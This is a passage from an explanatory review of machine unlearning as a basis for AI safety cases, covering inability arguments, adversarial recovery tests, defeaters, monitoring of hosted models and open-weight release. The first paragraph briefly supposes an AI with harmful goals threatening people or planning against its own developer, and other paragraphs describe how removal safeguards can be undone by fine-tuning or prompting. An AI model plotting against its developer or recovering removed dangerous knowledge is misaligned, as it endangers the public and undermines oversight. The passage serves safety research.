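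Unlearning is attractive here because it is becoming harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on this inability argument and later ones could not, since models would eventually cross dangerous thresholds. If a developer could remove one dangerous subject from an otherwise very capable model, the argument would still work for that subject. Roger extends this to harm by the model itself. An AI that knew no virology would find it hard to threaten people with a biological weapon, whatever its goals, and one that knew little about its developer would find it harder to plan against that developer.

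Recovery tests are useful evidence even for models that nobody will release. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers regard resistance to many kinds of tampering as convincing evidence that a model lacks a harmful ability. The reasoning is that if the developer's own testers can't recover the content with full access to the weights, a user who can only ask questions is unlikely to. O'Brien and colleagues present this as progress toward inability cases for private models. For public models, they describe data filtering and Circuit Breakers as useful but breakable.

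Any such case has several defeaters. Users may supply the missing content in the prompt, the model may work it out from what it was allowed to keep, and later training may teach it again. Roger expects removal to help least with the first two, and to help less as models get better at rediscovering things, so he does not expect it to hold for a radically superhuman system. The developer of a hosted model can address these defeaters by monitoring its use, but then part of the case again depends on control.

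Removal can also weaken other safeguards. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security weaknesses may fail to notice them in new settings. This would matter if the developer relied on the model to avoid or report them. The evidence is mixed, since Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more easily than an ordinary model did. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be part of a safety framework but not a complete solution.

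Goemans and colleagues expect a safety case for an openly released system to need more foresight, because nobody can withdraw the model when a new danger appears. The developer would have to set the recovery budget to match the resources attackers could have, and the better methods they will have, over the years the weights stay in circulation. Few developers publish even the adversarial fine-tuning tests that such a case would start from. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running these tests before release.
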